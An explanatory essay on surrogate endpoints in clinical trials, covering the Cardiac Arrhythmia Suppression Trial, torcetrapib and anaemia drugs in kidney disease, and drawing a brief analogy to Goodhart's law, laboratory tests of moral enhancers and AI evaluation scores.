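# Failed surrogate endpoints in drug trials, and what they imply for judging moral enhancers and AI systems by test scores

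## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why are drugs judged by one?

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome they care about, because they expect it to predict that outcome. A drug for high blood pressure is meant to prevent strokes and heart attacks, for example, but the trial that gets it onto the market may judge it by blood pressure alone. Using surrogates gets drugs to patients years sooner, but it has also gone badly wrong. *Can measurements show if a treatment works?* (Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, 2020) describes how millions of people in the 1980s took drugs that corrected an irregular heartbeat, until a large study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, found that the drugs were killing patients.

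Knowing when to trust a substitute measure is mostly a medical problem, with a large statistical literature, but similar problems arise in other fields. Some researchers look for drugs that would make people kinder or less violent, and judge the drugs by people's scores on games and questionnaires. Companies that build AI systems decide whether to release them based partly on test scores.

In medicine, the *final outcome* is what a treatment is ultimately supposed to change, such as whether a patient has a stroke or dies. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator (the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes it in terms of how a person "feels, functions or survives". A *marker* is a measurable sign of a bodily state, such as blood glucose or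 blood pressure. According to the glossary, a marker does not measure how a person feels, functions or survives. A *surrogate endpoint*, or *surrogate*, is a measure that stands in for the final outcome in a trial because researchers expect it to predict the treatment's effect on that outcome.

A marker is a measurable fact about the body, and it becomes a surrogate when someone uses it to stand in for a clinical outcome. The same marker can work well for one purpose and badly for another. Someone with type 1 diabetes needs blood glucose readings to set the insulin dose, but a new drug that lowers glucose won't necessarily prevent heart attacks.

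Blood pressure is the standard example because the gap between marker and outcome is easy to see. The biostatistician Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, pointed out that lowering a high reading gives the patient no immediate benefit. All the benefit comes from preventing strokes and heart attacks later.

Other common pairs are cholesterol for heart attacks, bone density for fractures, and tumour shrinkage for survival. A surrogate can also be a behaviour rather than a marker. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) mentions a trial of a programme to change people's habits that used fruit and vegetable consumption as a surrogate for heart disease. Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main measure range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and on how strictly one defines the term (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting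 of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*).

### Why trials use surrogates

Two drugs that the FDA approved in 2026 show the difference in trial size (Campbell, 2026, in *Cardiology Drug Pipeline 2026*). The trial of baxdrostat, for high blood pressure that other drugs have failed to control, included 794 patients. By week 12, systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) had fallen 9.8 mm Hg more on the higher dose than on placebo. The trial of asundexian, for preventing another stroke in people who have recently had one, included 12,327 patients.

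Drugs are judged by surrogate endpoints because their effect on outcomes such as stroke is hard to detect. *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease* (Adler, Agodoa and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. Over about four years, only 4.0% had a stroke, and lowering systolic pressure by 5 mm Hg cut the risk of stroke by 13%. If 4% of an untreated group would have a stroke in four years, a drug with that effect would bring the figure down to roughly 3.5%, and a trial would have to distinguish a difference of half a percentage point from chance.

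A textbook formula gives the number of people this takes in each *arm* (an arm is one of the groups that a trial compares, such as the drug arm or the placebo arm). With the usual settings, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, it is

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(v_1 + v_2)}{d^2}$$

where *d* is the expected difference between the arms and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the variances of the measure within each arm. For stroke, *d* is 0.0052 and the variances are about 0.038 and 0.034, so *n* comes out near 21,000 people per arm, each followed for four years. Now do it for blood pressure. The difference is 5 mm Hg, and the spread among participants in the pooled trials was about 20 mm Hg, which makes each variance 400. The answer is about 250 people per arm, and the result is in within weeks.

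That estimate is rough, and trial designers can reduce the larger number by recruiting people at high risk, such as patients who have just had a stroke, or by testing a drug with a bigger effect. But the gap is too wide for recruitment to close. When the outcome is rare and the benefit is modest, a trial that counts events needs thousands of patients, takes years and is expensive.

Besides saving time and money, surrogates help when the final outcome is hard to measure. Ellenberg gives the example of nutrition studies, where the best measures of body mass need scarce equipment, so researchers use weight and skinfold thickness instead. In cancer trials with long follow-up, many patients die of other causes or change treatments when the first one fails, and both make survival harder to compare. An earlier measure may then estimate the drug's effect more precisely. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint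 Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* also lists cases where waiting for the final outcome would be unethical. Such a case could arise once doctors know that treating high blood pressure prevents strokes, because they could hardly leave people on placebo for four years to count strokes.

Even when a surrogate is a good one, the small, short trial it allows reveals few side effects, and none that take years to appear. Manyara and colleagues wrote reporting rules for trials that use surrogates, and tried to illustrate each rule with a published example. They couldn't find one for the rule that researchers should tell participants the trial is using a surrogate, so they adapted wording from a trial protocol.

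### Two claims that sound alike

All of this assumes that the surrogate predicts what it is supposed to, which requires that changing the marker *with this treatment* makes people live longer. It is easy to confuse this with the claim that people with a better marker live longer.

Men with grey hair die sooner, on average, than men without it, but dyeing their hair doesn't help them live longer, and nobody thinks it does. It is much easier to assume that changing a marker will help patients when the marker is a substance in the blood with a plausible role in the disease.

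To show that a marker goes with survival, researchers can measure it in a large group of people and record who survives. To show that changing it with a drug helps, they need trials that randomly assign people to the drug or a comparison and record both the marker and the final outcome. *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?* (Lassere, Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes both kinds of evidence for blood pressure. Large cohort studies found more strokes and heart attacks among people with high readings, and randomised trials then found that lowering blood pressure reduced both. The drop in strokes was close to what people had expected from the cohort studies, which is a large part of why blood pressure has its reputation as a surrogate endpoint.

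Even so, a fall in blood pressure predicts strokes better than it predicts deaths. Lassere and colleagues examined 18 trials and worked out how far a drug must lower blood pressure before one can predict fewer strokes, but they could not find such a figure for deaths from any cause. The drugs may still save lives, since the pooled analysis of 48 trials found 5% fewer deaths from cardiovascular disease for each 5 mm Hg reduction. But a fall in blood pressure, on its own, predicted deaths from any cause too weakly for anyone to rely on it in a new trial.

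Two results reported in 2026 show that a drug can improve a surrogate without improving patients' outcomes. Lipoprotein(a) is a cholesterol-carrying particle, and people with a lot of it in their blood have more heart attacks. The drug pelacarsen lowered it by 78% on average in more than 8,300 adults with cardiovascular disease, but the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026) describes the effect on cardiovascular outcomes as "unexpectedly neutral". One trial of one drug doesn't settle whether lowering lipoprotein(a) could ever help, but it does show that the 78% fall didn't predict what pelacarsen would do for these patients. Ziltivekimab, a drug against inflammation, lowered inflammatory markers as intended in more than 6,300 patients but made almost no difference to their rate of major cardiovascular events (a hazard ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no difference). Campbell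 adds that serious infections were more common on the drug.

In the early 1990s, doctors knew that HIV patients with more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, did better. Then a large trial of the drug zidovudine in people without symptoms found an effect on the CD4 count but none on disease progression or death. Ellenberg also gives an example of the opposite mismatch. Interferon gamma protected people with a rare immune disorder against serious infections without changing the laboratory markers that were supposed to explain the benefit, so a trial that relied on those markers would have led researchers to reject an effective drug.

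The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", a line the field still repeats. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, which quotes it, observes that proposed surrogates usually predict how individual patients fare but less often predict what a treatment does. Bodies that decide which treatments a health system will pay for therefore give the most weight to evidence about treatment effects, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*.

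The words "with this treatment" matter as well, because two drugs can move the same marker by different routes, and evidence about one may not carry over to the other. Gosho, Nagashima and Sato (2012) therefore say in *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* that the idea of a surrogate is useful only when the final outcome, the class of treatment and the population are specified. The claim that blood pressure is a good surrogate, for example, is incomplete without those three details.

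Baxdrostat, the first drug of its class, is a current test of how far blood pressure can be relied on as a surrogate. The trials that linked lower pressure to fewer strokes all used other kinds of drug. They covered every class available at the time, which is a decent reason for optimism about a new one. But this is still an extrapolation, and the FDA warns that drugs which did well on an accepted surrogate in one setting have turned out useless or harmful in another, usually through effects that the surrogate does not measure. In November 2026 ICER, an American group that assesses the value of medicines, called for trials that compare baxdrostat and a similar drug with existing ones on strokes and heart attacks (*Institute for Clinical and Economic Review Publishes Final Evidence Report on Treatments*, 2026). Its panel voted 14 to 0 that the evidence so far was not adequate to show that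 baxdrostat does patients more good than the older drugs.

### Goodhart's law, and tests outside medicine

Economists met a similar problem in the early 1970s, when central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, partly because of the oil shock and other upheavals, but the breakdown was worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the remark as a throwaway joke based on only limited observation.

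*Goodhart's law*, which began as a joke, holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people make it a target. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the name to several distinct failures. In each, people pursue a metric to the point where improving it further does no good or does harm.

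This fits drugs only in part. Goodhart's explanation was partly about incentives. People who are held to a target change their conduct to meet it, and the authorities like to be able to report success. Incentives can influence which compounds a company develops, but not how a patient's arteries respond to a drug. Strathern's version is also too strong, and should keep Goodhart's word "tend". Drug developers have been trying to lower blood pressure for more than half a century, and in the trials that Adler and colleagues pooled, the first of them published in 1972, bigger falls in pressure still went with bigger falls in risk.

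Two kinds of test outside medicine raise the same question as a surrogate endpoint. A *moral enhancer* is a drug or other intervention meant to make people morally better in motive or conduct. Its final outcome is how people really behave, which is slow and difficult to observe, so researchers may instead use a *laboratory moral score*, which is a result from an economic game (such as how much money a volunteer shares with a stranger), a hypothetical dilemma or a questionnaire that they take as a sign of moral improvement. An *eval* is a test that developers or outside evaluators run on an AI system before or apart from real use, and whose score guides decisions about training or release. The final outcome is what the system does to and for the people who use it or live with its effects. A trial of a moral enhancer has to establish whether a drug that raises sharing in the game also improves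 conduct outside it, and a developer has to know whether training that raises the score makes the system better for people. These questions remain open even if people who share more in the game treat others better, or AI systems with higher scores serve their users better, as may well be true.

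## What happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial?

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats prevent deaths in people who have had a heart attack. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial, which began enrolling patients in June 1987. Less than two years later, its organisers stopped testing two of the three drugs because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of patients on placebo.

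### The case for treating extra beats

By the 1980s, researchers had found that heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. In an extra beat, the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) contract too early, and many patients never notice it. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that extra beats predicted death even after researchers allowed for how well the heart was pumping. A causal link was plausible because an early beat can trigger ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Some drugs suppressed extra beats, so the reasoning was that they should also lower the risk of sudden death, as the cardiologist Mike Lauer explains in NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

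Both premises were correct, but no trial had ruled out that the extra beats were only a sign of damaged heart muscle and not a cause of death, or that the drugs had other effects that could kill patients.

*Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) describes the routine that doctors had based on this reasoning. Several weeks after the heart attack, the patient wore a Holter monitor, a portable device that records heartbeats over many hours. If it picked up a lot of extra beats, the doctor prescribed a drug and repeated the recording. If most of the extra beats were gone on the second recording, the drug appeared to be working, and the patient stayed on it long term.

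The drugs' manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial's first results came out. The FDA had approved the two drugs for life-threatening rhythms and for some milder ones that caused symptoms, but Maloney reports that doctors also used them widely to suppress benign extra beats. He also reports that advertisements in medical journals played down the drugs' risk of causing dangerous rhythms.

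Doctors had seen the drugs suppress abnormal heartbeats, but whether this saved lives was in dispute. Even so, Lauer recalls that many doctors thought a trial with a placebo arm would be unethical because it seemed so obvious that the drugs worked.

Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* notes that a 1983 systematic review had already found no evidence that such drugs reduced deaths. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes an earlier warning sign from a 1980 trial of a related drug, lorcainide, in which nine of 49 treated patients died, compared with one on placebo. The investigators put this down to chance, the company dropped the drug for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993.

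Experts also disagreed about whether suppressing extra beats should be enough to get a drug approved. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, summarises the philosopher Bennett Holman's account of the dispute. The FDA and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether trials should count deaths or extra beats. Most of the speakers favoured extra beats, and the cardiologist who led the panel had company support and kept critics from getting a proper discussion. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing extra beats did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann accepts this account for the sake of argument, and it is only one reading of the history, but it suggests that the profession was less united than the prescribing figures imply.

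### How the trial worked

A pilot study of about 500 patients had checked that the drugs could suppress extra beats after a heart attack, but it was too small to show whether they affected survival. For the full trial, 27 centres planned to randomise 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

Patients could join if they had at least six extra beats an hour, mild or no symptoms, and a somewhat weakened heart. They first took encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and both they and their doctors knew which. The doctors looked for a drug and dose that cut extra beats by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, according to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Only patients who reached those thresholds entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to stay on the drug that had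 worked for them or switch to a matching placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

Every patient in the comparison had therefore already achieved the surrogate, which makes CAST a clean test. When a drug fails to prevent deaths in an ordinary trial, its defenders can say that it didn't move the marker enough, or moved it in too few people. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues point out that cardiologists would probably have said this if CAST had randomised everyone, particularly if it had found no difference between the arms. The trial also copied what doctors did in practice, including the repeat recording, so they could hardly dismiss the result as irrelevant to their own patients.

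Because of its design, CAST compared continuing a drug with stopping it, and starting a drug might have different effects. Patients who did badly in the open phase never entered the comparison. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues say that selecting patients this way generally makes a treatment look more effective and safer than it is. If anything, this selection favored the drugs in CAST.

### The interim results of 1989

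The trial's independent safety board reviewed the accumulating data in April 1989. By 30 March, doctors had tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and 1,727 of them (75%) had responded and been randomised. Of these, 1,455 were in the encainide and flecainide part of the trial and 272 in the moricizine part.

The investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989) covers an average of 10 months of follow-up, during which 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Deaths from arrhythmia and cardiac arrests that patients survived together numbered 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo, a relative risk of 3.6.

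The institute announced the findings that month, more than three months before the medical journal published them. Many doctors were furious to learn of them from newspapers and television at about the same time as their patients. The Ohio State Medical Association drew up an emergency resolution asking government agencies to tell doctors first in future. According to Maloney, the institute argued that alerting doctors separately would have taken several months and might have led to deaths.

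### The final results of 1991

*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) gives the final analysis, which covers 43 more patients than the interim one. Follow-up again averaged 10 months. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

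| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Arrhythmia accounts for most, but not all, of the excess deaths. Patients on the drugs were also more likely to die of other heart problems. Seventeen of them did, and 11 of those deaths, compared with three in the placebo group, were from a new heart attack followed by shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working.

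Nonfatal events were about equally common in the two arms. Echt and colleagues found no difference in fainting, attacks of rapid rhythm, heart failure, angina, repeat heart attacks, or the need for a pacemaker or bypass surgery. So a doctor who saw these patients regularly would have had no warning from their symptoms, and the recordings would have looked better than before. The extra deaths were also hard to notice in a single practice, because deaths among heart patients are not surprising and a doctor with 20 patients like these on the drugs would expect about 1.7 deaths in 10 months instead of 0.7.

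The dose-finding phase gave no warning either. *New insights into the definition and meaning of proarrhythmia* (1994), an analysis of 3,840 patients by the investigators of CAST and its pilot study, found that sustained but non-fatal episodes of rapid heart rhythm were no more common on the drugs (0.4%) than on placebo (0.5%), but deaths from arrhythmia were three times as common on the drugs (1.6% against 0.5%).

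Company databases held records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide, but Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, report that these records contained no sign that the drugs were harmful. CAST found the harm with about 730 treated patients because it had a placebo arm. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) gives the death rate on placebo as 3.9% a year, which was unusually low for people who had recently had a heart attack. Without the placebo arm, the deaths among patients taking the drugs might well have been attributed to their existing heart disease.

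### Patients who would have done well anyway

The death rate on placebo may have been low partly because the trial selected people whose extra beats were easy to suppress. Researchers later compared two groups of patients from CAST and its sequel, 1,778 whose extra beats were easy to suppress and 1,173 whose beats were hard to suppress. Deaths from arrhythmia and survived cardiac arrests, counted together, were 41% less common in the first group. Fewer patients in that group had a history of heart failure or an earlier heart attack, but their risk was still 34% lower after the researchers adjusted for such differences.

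This could have badly misled anyone who judged the drugs without a placebo arm. They would naturally have compared treated patients whose extra beats went away with treated patients whose extra beats didn't. The first group would have lived longer, and the drug would have seemed to be the reason. In CAST, both arms consisted of patients who had responded to the drugs, so their better outlook could not favour either arm.

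The extra beats still predicted death, as in earlier studies. Patients whose beats increased markedly during dose-finding were later 2.3 times as likely to die of arrhythmia, even if they did not stay on a drug. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment worsens the outcome.

### How the moricizine part ended

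In 1989 the patients on moricizine had not died at a significantly higher rate, though few patients were taking it. The investigators continued the trial with that drug alone, as CAST-II. They changed the protocol to recruit people at higher risk, with weaker hearts and more serious arrhythmias, and allowed a higher dose. They also added a placebo group to the first two weeks of treatment, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), 1,325 patients enrolled.

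The harm appeared in those two weeks. Of 665 patients who began moricizine, 17 died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Among patients who continued to long-term treatment, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The investigators stopped the trial in August 1991 because of the early deaths and because they estimated a less than 8% chance of ever finding a survival benefit.

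The original trial could not measure this kind of early harm from encainide and flecainide, because everyone took a drug in the open-label first phase, with no placebo group for comparison. Its death figures exclude that phase, so they may understate the danger.

### Why did the drugs kill people?

Echt and colleagues wrote that the mechanism by which encainide and flecainide increased deaths remained unknown. Later research has produced a likely explanation but has not confirmed it.

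All three drugs block the channels through which sodium enters heart cells, and this slows the electrical wave that makes the heart contract. Normally the wave dies out once it has crossed the heart, because the tissue behind it needs a moment to recover and cannot fire again. After a heart attack, though, the wave may have to travel around a scar. If the tissue at the start of the loop has recovered by the time the wave gets back, the wave can go round again, and it may keep circling many times faster than a normal heartbeat. Cardiologists call this re-entry. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, give the condition for it. The length of tissue that is still recovering behind the front of the wave is

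$$\text{wavelength} = \text{conduction speed} \times \text{recovery time}$$

and the wave can only circulate if this is shorter than the loop. Take some round numbers for illustration. At 50 cm a second, with a recovery time of a fifth of a second, the wavelength is 10 cm, so a wave cannot circulate in a 7 cm loop. If a drug slows the wave to 30 cm a second and the recovery time stays the same, the wavelength falls to 6 cm, and now it can. The same drug might still suppress the stray beats that show up on a recording.

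A poor blood supply probably makes this worse, because it also disturbs conduction. Anderson, Platia and colleagues (1994), in *Interaction of baseline characteristics with the hazard of encainide, flecainide, and moricizine*, looked for patients in whom the drugs were especially dangerous. In people who had had a non-Q-wave heart attack, a type that tends to leave more living muscle at risk of further attacks, encainide and flecainide multiplied the risk of death or cardiac arrest by 7.9, compared with 1.8 in other patients. The researchers found this difference by searching through many characteristics after the trial was over. Such searches produce some differences by chance, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

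Another analysis fits the same idea. Within a year, about 21% of patients in each arm had an event probably caused by a shortage of blood to the heart, but 55 of these events were fatal on the drugs and only 17 on placebo. On this reading, the drugs made people less likely to survive such events rather than more likely to have them, which would also explain the extra deaths from heart attack and shock.

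Several findings are still hard to explain. In laboratory studies, flecainide made abnormal rhythms easier to provoke in hearts damaged by an earlier heart attack, but *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) describes these rhythms as relatively stable, which does not match how patients in CAST died. Doctors had also expected drugs of this kind to cause harm soon after the first doses, but the excess deaths on encainide and flecainide were spread over the whole follow-up. Moricizine did cause harm early, and patients taking it with diuretics were at greater risk. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the drugs may have killed in different ways in different groups of patients.

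Cardiologists also disagree about how widely the CAST result applies. Guidelines now advise against flecainide for people with almost any structural heart disease. Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* that this is too restrictive, because most CAST patients had had a recent heart attack and few had had a procedure to restore blood flow. They cite studies in which patients with stable coronary disease did at least as well on flecainide as on other drugs. They may be right, but doctors chose which patients in those studies got flecainide, and CAST illustrates how patients can look well on a drug because they would have done well anyway. Tsiachris and colleagues also call for randomised trials.

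### How many people did the drugs kill?

In *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore claimed that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people over two years while CAST was enrolling patients, a toll he compared to American combat losses in Korea or Vietnam. *Testing Treatments* goes further, saying that at their peak the drugs killed more Americans *every year* than died in action in the whole Vietnam war. More than 40,000 Americans died in action in that war, so this claim cannot come from Moore's figure, which averages about 25,000 deaths a year.

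The simplest way to estimate the deaths is to multiply the number of people taking the drugs by the extra risk found in the trial. With 200,000 people on encainide or flecainide and 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients over 10 months, this gives nearly 10,000 deaths in that time, or about 11,600 a year. But it assumes all 200,000 were like the patients in CAST. Many took the drugs for rhythm problems in the upper chambers of the heart, where Maloney thought the danger was lower, and others already had life-threatening rhythms. Reaching 50,000 deaths also requires attributing deaths to older drugs that CAST never tested.

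In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tried to check the claim against national statistics. Flecainide went on sale in 1986 and encainide in 1987, and sales of this type of drug fell by 75% after CAST, so a large death toll should have caused a temporary rise in deaths from coronary disease. They found none. The rate was 126 per 100,000 people in 1985, 114 and 110 in the peak sales years of 1987 and 1988, and 103 in 1990. The peak-year rates were slightly below the roughly 117 and 112 expected from a straight line between the 1985 and 1990 figures. The researchers said their data easily excluded a departure of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year from the trend.

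That is decent evidence against a sudden wave of deaths from the new drugs, but it is much weaker evidence on whether antiarrhythmic drugs as a whole were killing people. The same study found that total sales of this broad class were falling slightly before CAST, because encainide and flecainide had largely taken business from older drugs. Later trials found higher death rates on some of those older drugs too. If the old drugs were about as dangerous as the new ones, patients who switched would have kept dying at the same rate, and the national figures would show no rise.

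## How can a drug improve a marker and harm the patient?

A drug never affects only the marker. It can move the marker as intended and still leave patients worse off, because it does damage elsewhere in the body or because the marker mattered less to their survival than doctors thought. In CAST, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but probably also made lethal rhythms easier to sustain.

Fleming and DeMets discuss CAST and similar failures in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (1996), where they use simple diagrams to sort out the causes. A surrogate can mislead in these ways:

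- The marker is not on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. The disease changes both, so correcting the marker does nothing for the patient.
- The disease does its harm by several paths, and the drug blocks only the one that runs through the marker.
- The drug works by a path that the marker does not register. Interferon gamma, which prevented infections without changing the laboratory markers, is an example. Here the danger is that researchers throw away a good drug.
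- The drug has effects of its own that have nothing to do with the disease.

Most of this list explains why a drug might be useless rather than dangerous. Correcting a marker that plays no part in the disease wastes time and money but doesn't kill anyone. For patients to do worse than on placebo, either the drug must also do damage by some other path, or moving the marker that far must itself be harmful. The diagrams leave out the second possibility.

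It helps to write the drug's effect as a sum:

$$\text{effect on patients} = b \times (\text{effect on the marker}) + e$$

Here *b* is how much better patients do when something moves the marker by one unit, and *e* is the drug's total effect on them by other paths. Someone who judges a drug by its marker assumes that *e* is small and that *b* is about the same for this drug, at this dose, as in the studies that made the marker look trustworthy. For each of the drugs below, at least one of these assumptions was wrong or is in serious doubt.

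### Torcetrapib: a side effect, and a marker that may not matter

People with more HDL cholesterol, the "good" kind, have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles and into others, including the LDL particles that clog arteries. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and about half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%, both large changes in the direction doctors wanted.

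The organisers planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years. According to the journal digest NEJM Clinician, they stopped the trial in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because more people were dying on the drug. There were 93 deaths with torcetrapib and 59 without it (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19). Major cardiovascular events, which the drug was supposed to prevent, were 25% more common with it.

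Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, but this is too small a rise to explain much of the increase in deaths. In the trials that Adler and colleagues pooled, a 5 mm Hg reduction went with 5% fewer cardiovascular deaths, so torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure should add about 6%. Deaths in ILLUMINATE rose by 58%. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that the increase appeared to include deaths from non-cardiovascular causes, which are hard to attribute to blood pressure. It also reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more died less often than those with a smaller rise. This is weaker evidence, because patients weren't randomised to a larger or smaller rise, and those who reacted strongly may have been healthier to begin with.

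The blood tests are a better clue to how torcetrapib caused harm. In patients on the drug, potassium fell while sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose. Aldosterone, a hormone from the adrenal glands, makes the kidneys retain salt and shed potassium, so these changes fit together, and they have no obvious connection with cholesterol. When the investigators looked back at the data, they found a higher risk of death among patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell, or bicarbonate rose, by more than the median. This analysis has the same weakness as the comparison by blood pressure. The investigators concluded that the drug had an effect besides blocking CETP, but could not rule out that blocking CETP was harmful too.

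So *e* was large and harmful. ILLUMINATE can't show whether *b* was zero, because a larger harm could have hidden a real benefit from higher HDL. Trials of later drugs that block the same protein give better evidence about *b*. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib had little effect on blood pressure, and each was tested in a trial with more than 12,000 patients. Both raised HDL, and evacetrapib more than doubled it, but neither drug reduced cardiovascular events. A fourth drug, anacetrapib, also doubled HDL and prevented some heart attacks, but only about as many as one would expect from its effect on the harmful kinds of cholesterol.

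These trials suggest that blocking CETP isn't deadly in itself and that torcetrapib killed people through some effect of its own. They also suggest that raising HDL in this way does little or nothing for the heart, so torcetrapib without the adrenal side effect would probably have been safe but barely effective.

### Drugs for anaemia in kidney disease: too much of a good thing?

Haemoglobin is the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to produce red cells, so people with kidney disease become anaemic. Epoetin and darbepoetin are manufactured versions of the hormone. They reliably raise haemoglobin, reduce the need for blood transfusions and can make people feel better.

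Doctors then had to decide how far to raise haemoglobin. A healthy adult has roughly 12 to 17 grams per decilitre of blood (g/dL). In observational studies and small trials, kidney patients with more than 12 g/dL had fewer cardiovascular complications and deaths than those with less. In 2000, a US expert panel recommended a target of 11 to 12 g/dL, and a later update allowed up to 13 in the hope of improving quality of life.

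*Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports CHOIR, a trial that compared two haemoglobin targets in 1,432 patients, all of whom received epoetin. The investigators randomly assigned 715 patients to a dose meant to bring haemoglobin to 13.5 g/dL and 717 to a dose meant to bring it to 11.3 g/dL, expecting fewer deaths and cardiovascular events with the higher target. Over a median of 16 months, 125 patients in the high-target group (17.5%) died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, compared with 97 (13.5%) in the low-target group (hazard ratio 1.34, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.74). That is about one extra event for every 25 patients assigned to the higher target. Quality of life improved about equally in both groups.

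The result is less certain than it looks. The confidence interval barely excludes no difference, and none of the four kinds of event differed significantly between the groups on its own. More of the high-target patients had a history of high blood pressure or bypass surgery at the start, and 38% of all patients left the study early without having had an event. The trial's safety board recommended stopping because the high target had less than a 5% chance of proving beneficial, not because the evidence of harm had crossed a preset threshold.

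A larger trial, TREAT, soon showed that a related drug, darbepoetin, carried a serious risk. *A trial of darbepoetin alfa in type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease* (Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues, 2009) compared darbepoetin, dosed to reach a haemoglobin of about 13, with a placebo. Patients on placebo got darbepoetin only if their haemoglobin dropped below 9.

| Patients in TREAT who had | Darbepoetin (2,012 patients) | Placebo (2,026 patients) |
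|---|---|---|
| Death or a cardiovascular event | 632 | 602 |
| Death or end-stage kidney disease | 652 | 618 |
| A stroke | 101 | 53 |
| A red-cell transfusion | 297 | 496 |

The first two rows were the trial's main outcomes, and the differences there could easily be chance, but the difference in strokes is unlikely to be. Darbepoetin nearly doubled the number of strokes, adding one for every 42 patients. It also spared about one patient in ten a transfusion, and patients reported a modest improvement in fatigue. Some patients might accept the added stroke risk for these benefits, for instance if they are hoping for a kidney transplant and transfusions would make a match harder to find. But they could not have learned of that risk from a haemoglobin reading.

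The usual reading of these trials is that haemoglobin helps up to a point and harms beyond it. In the sum above, *b* would be positive at 8 g/dL and negative around 13. This is plausible because blood with more red cells is thicker and may clot more easily.

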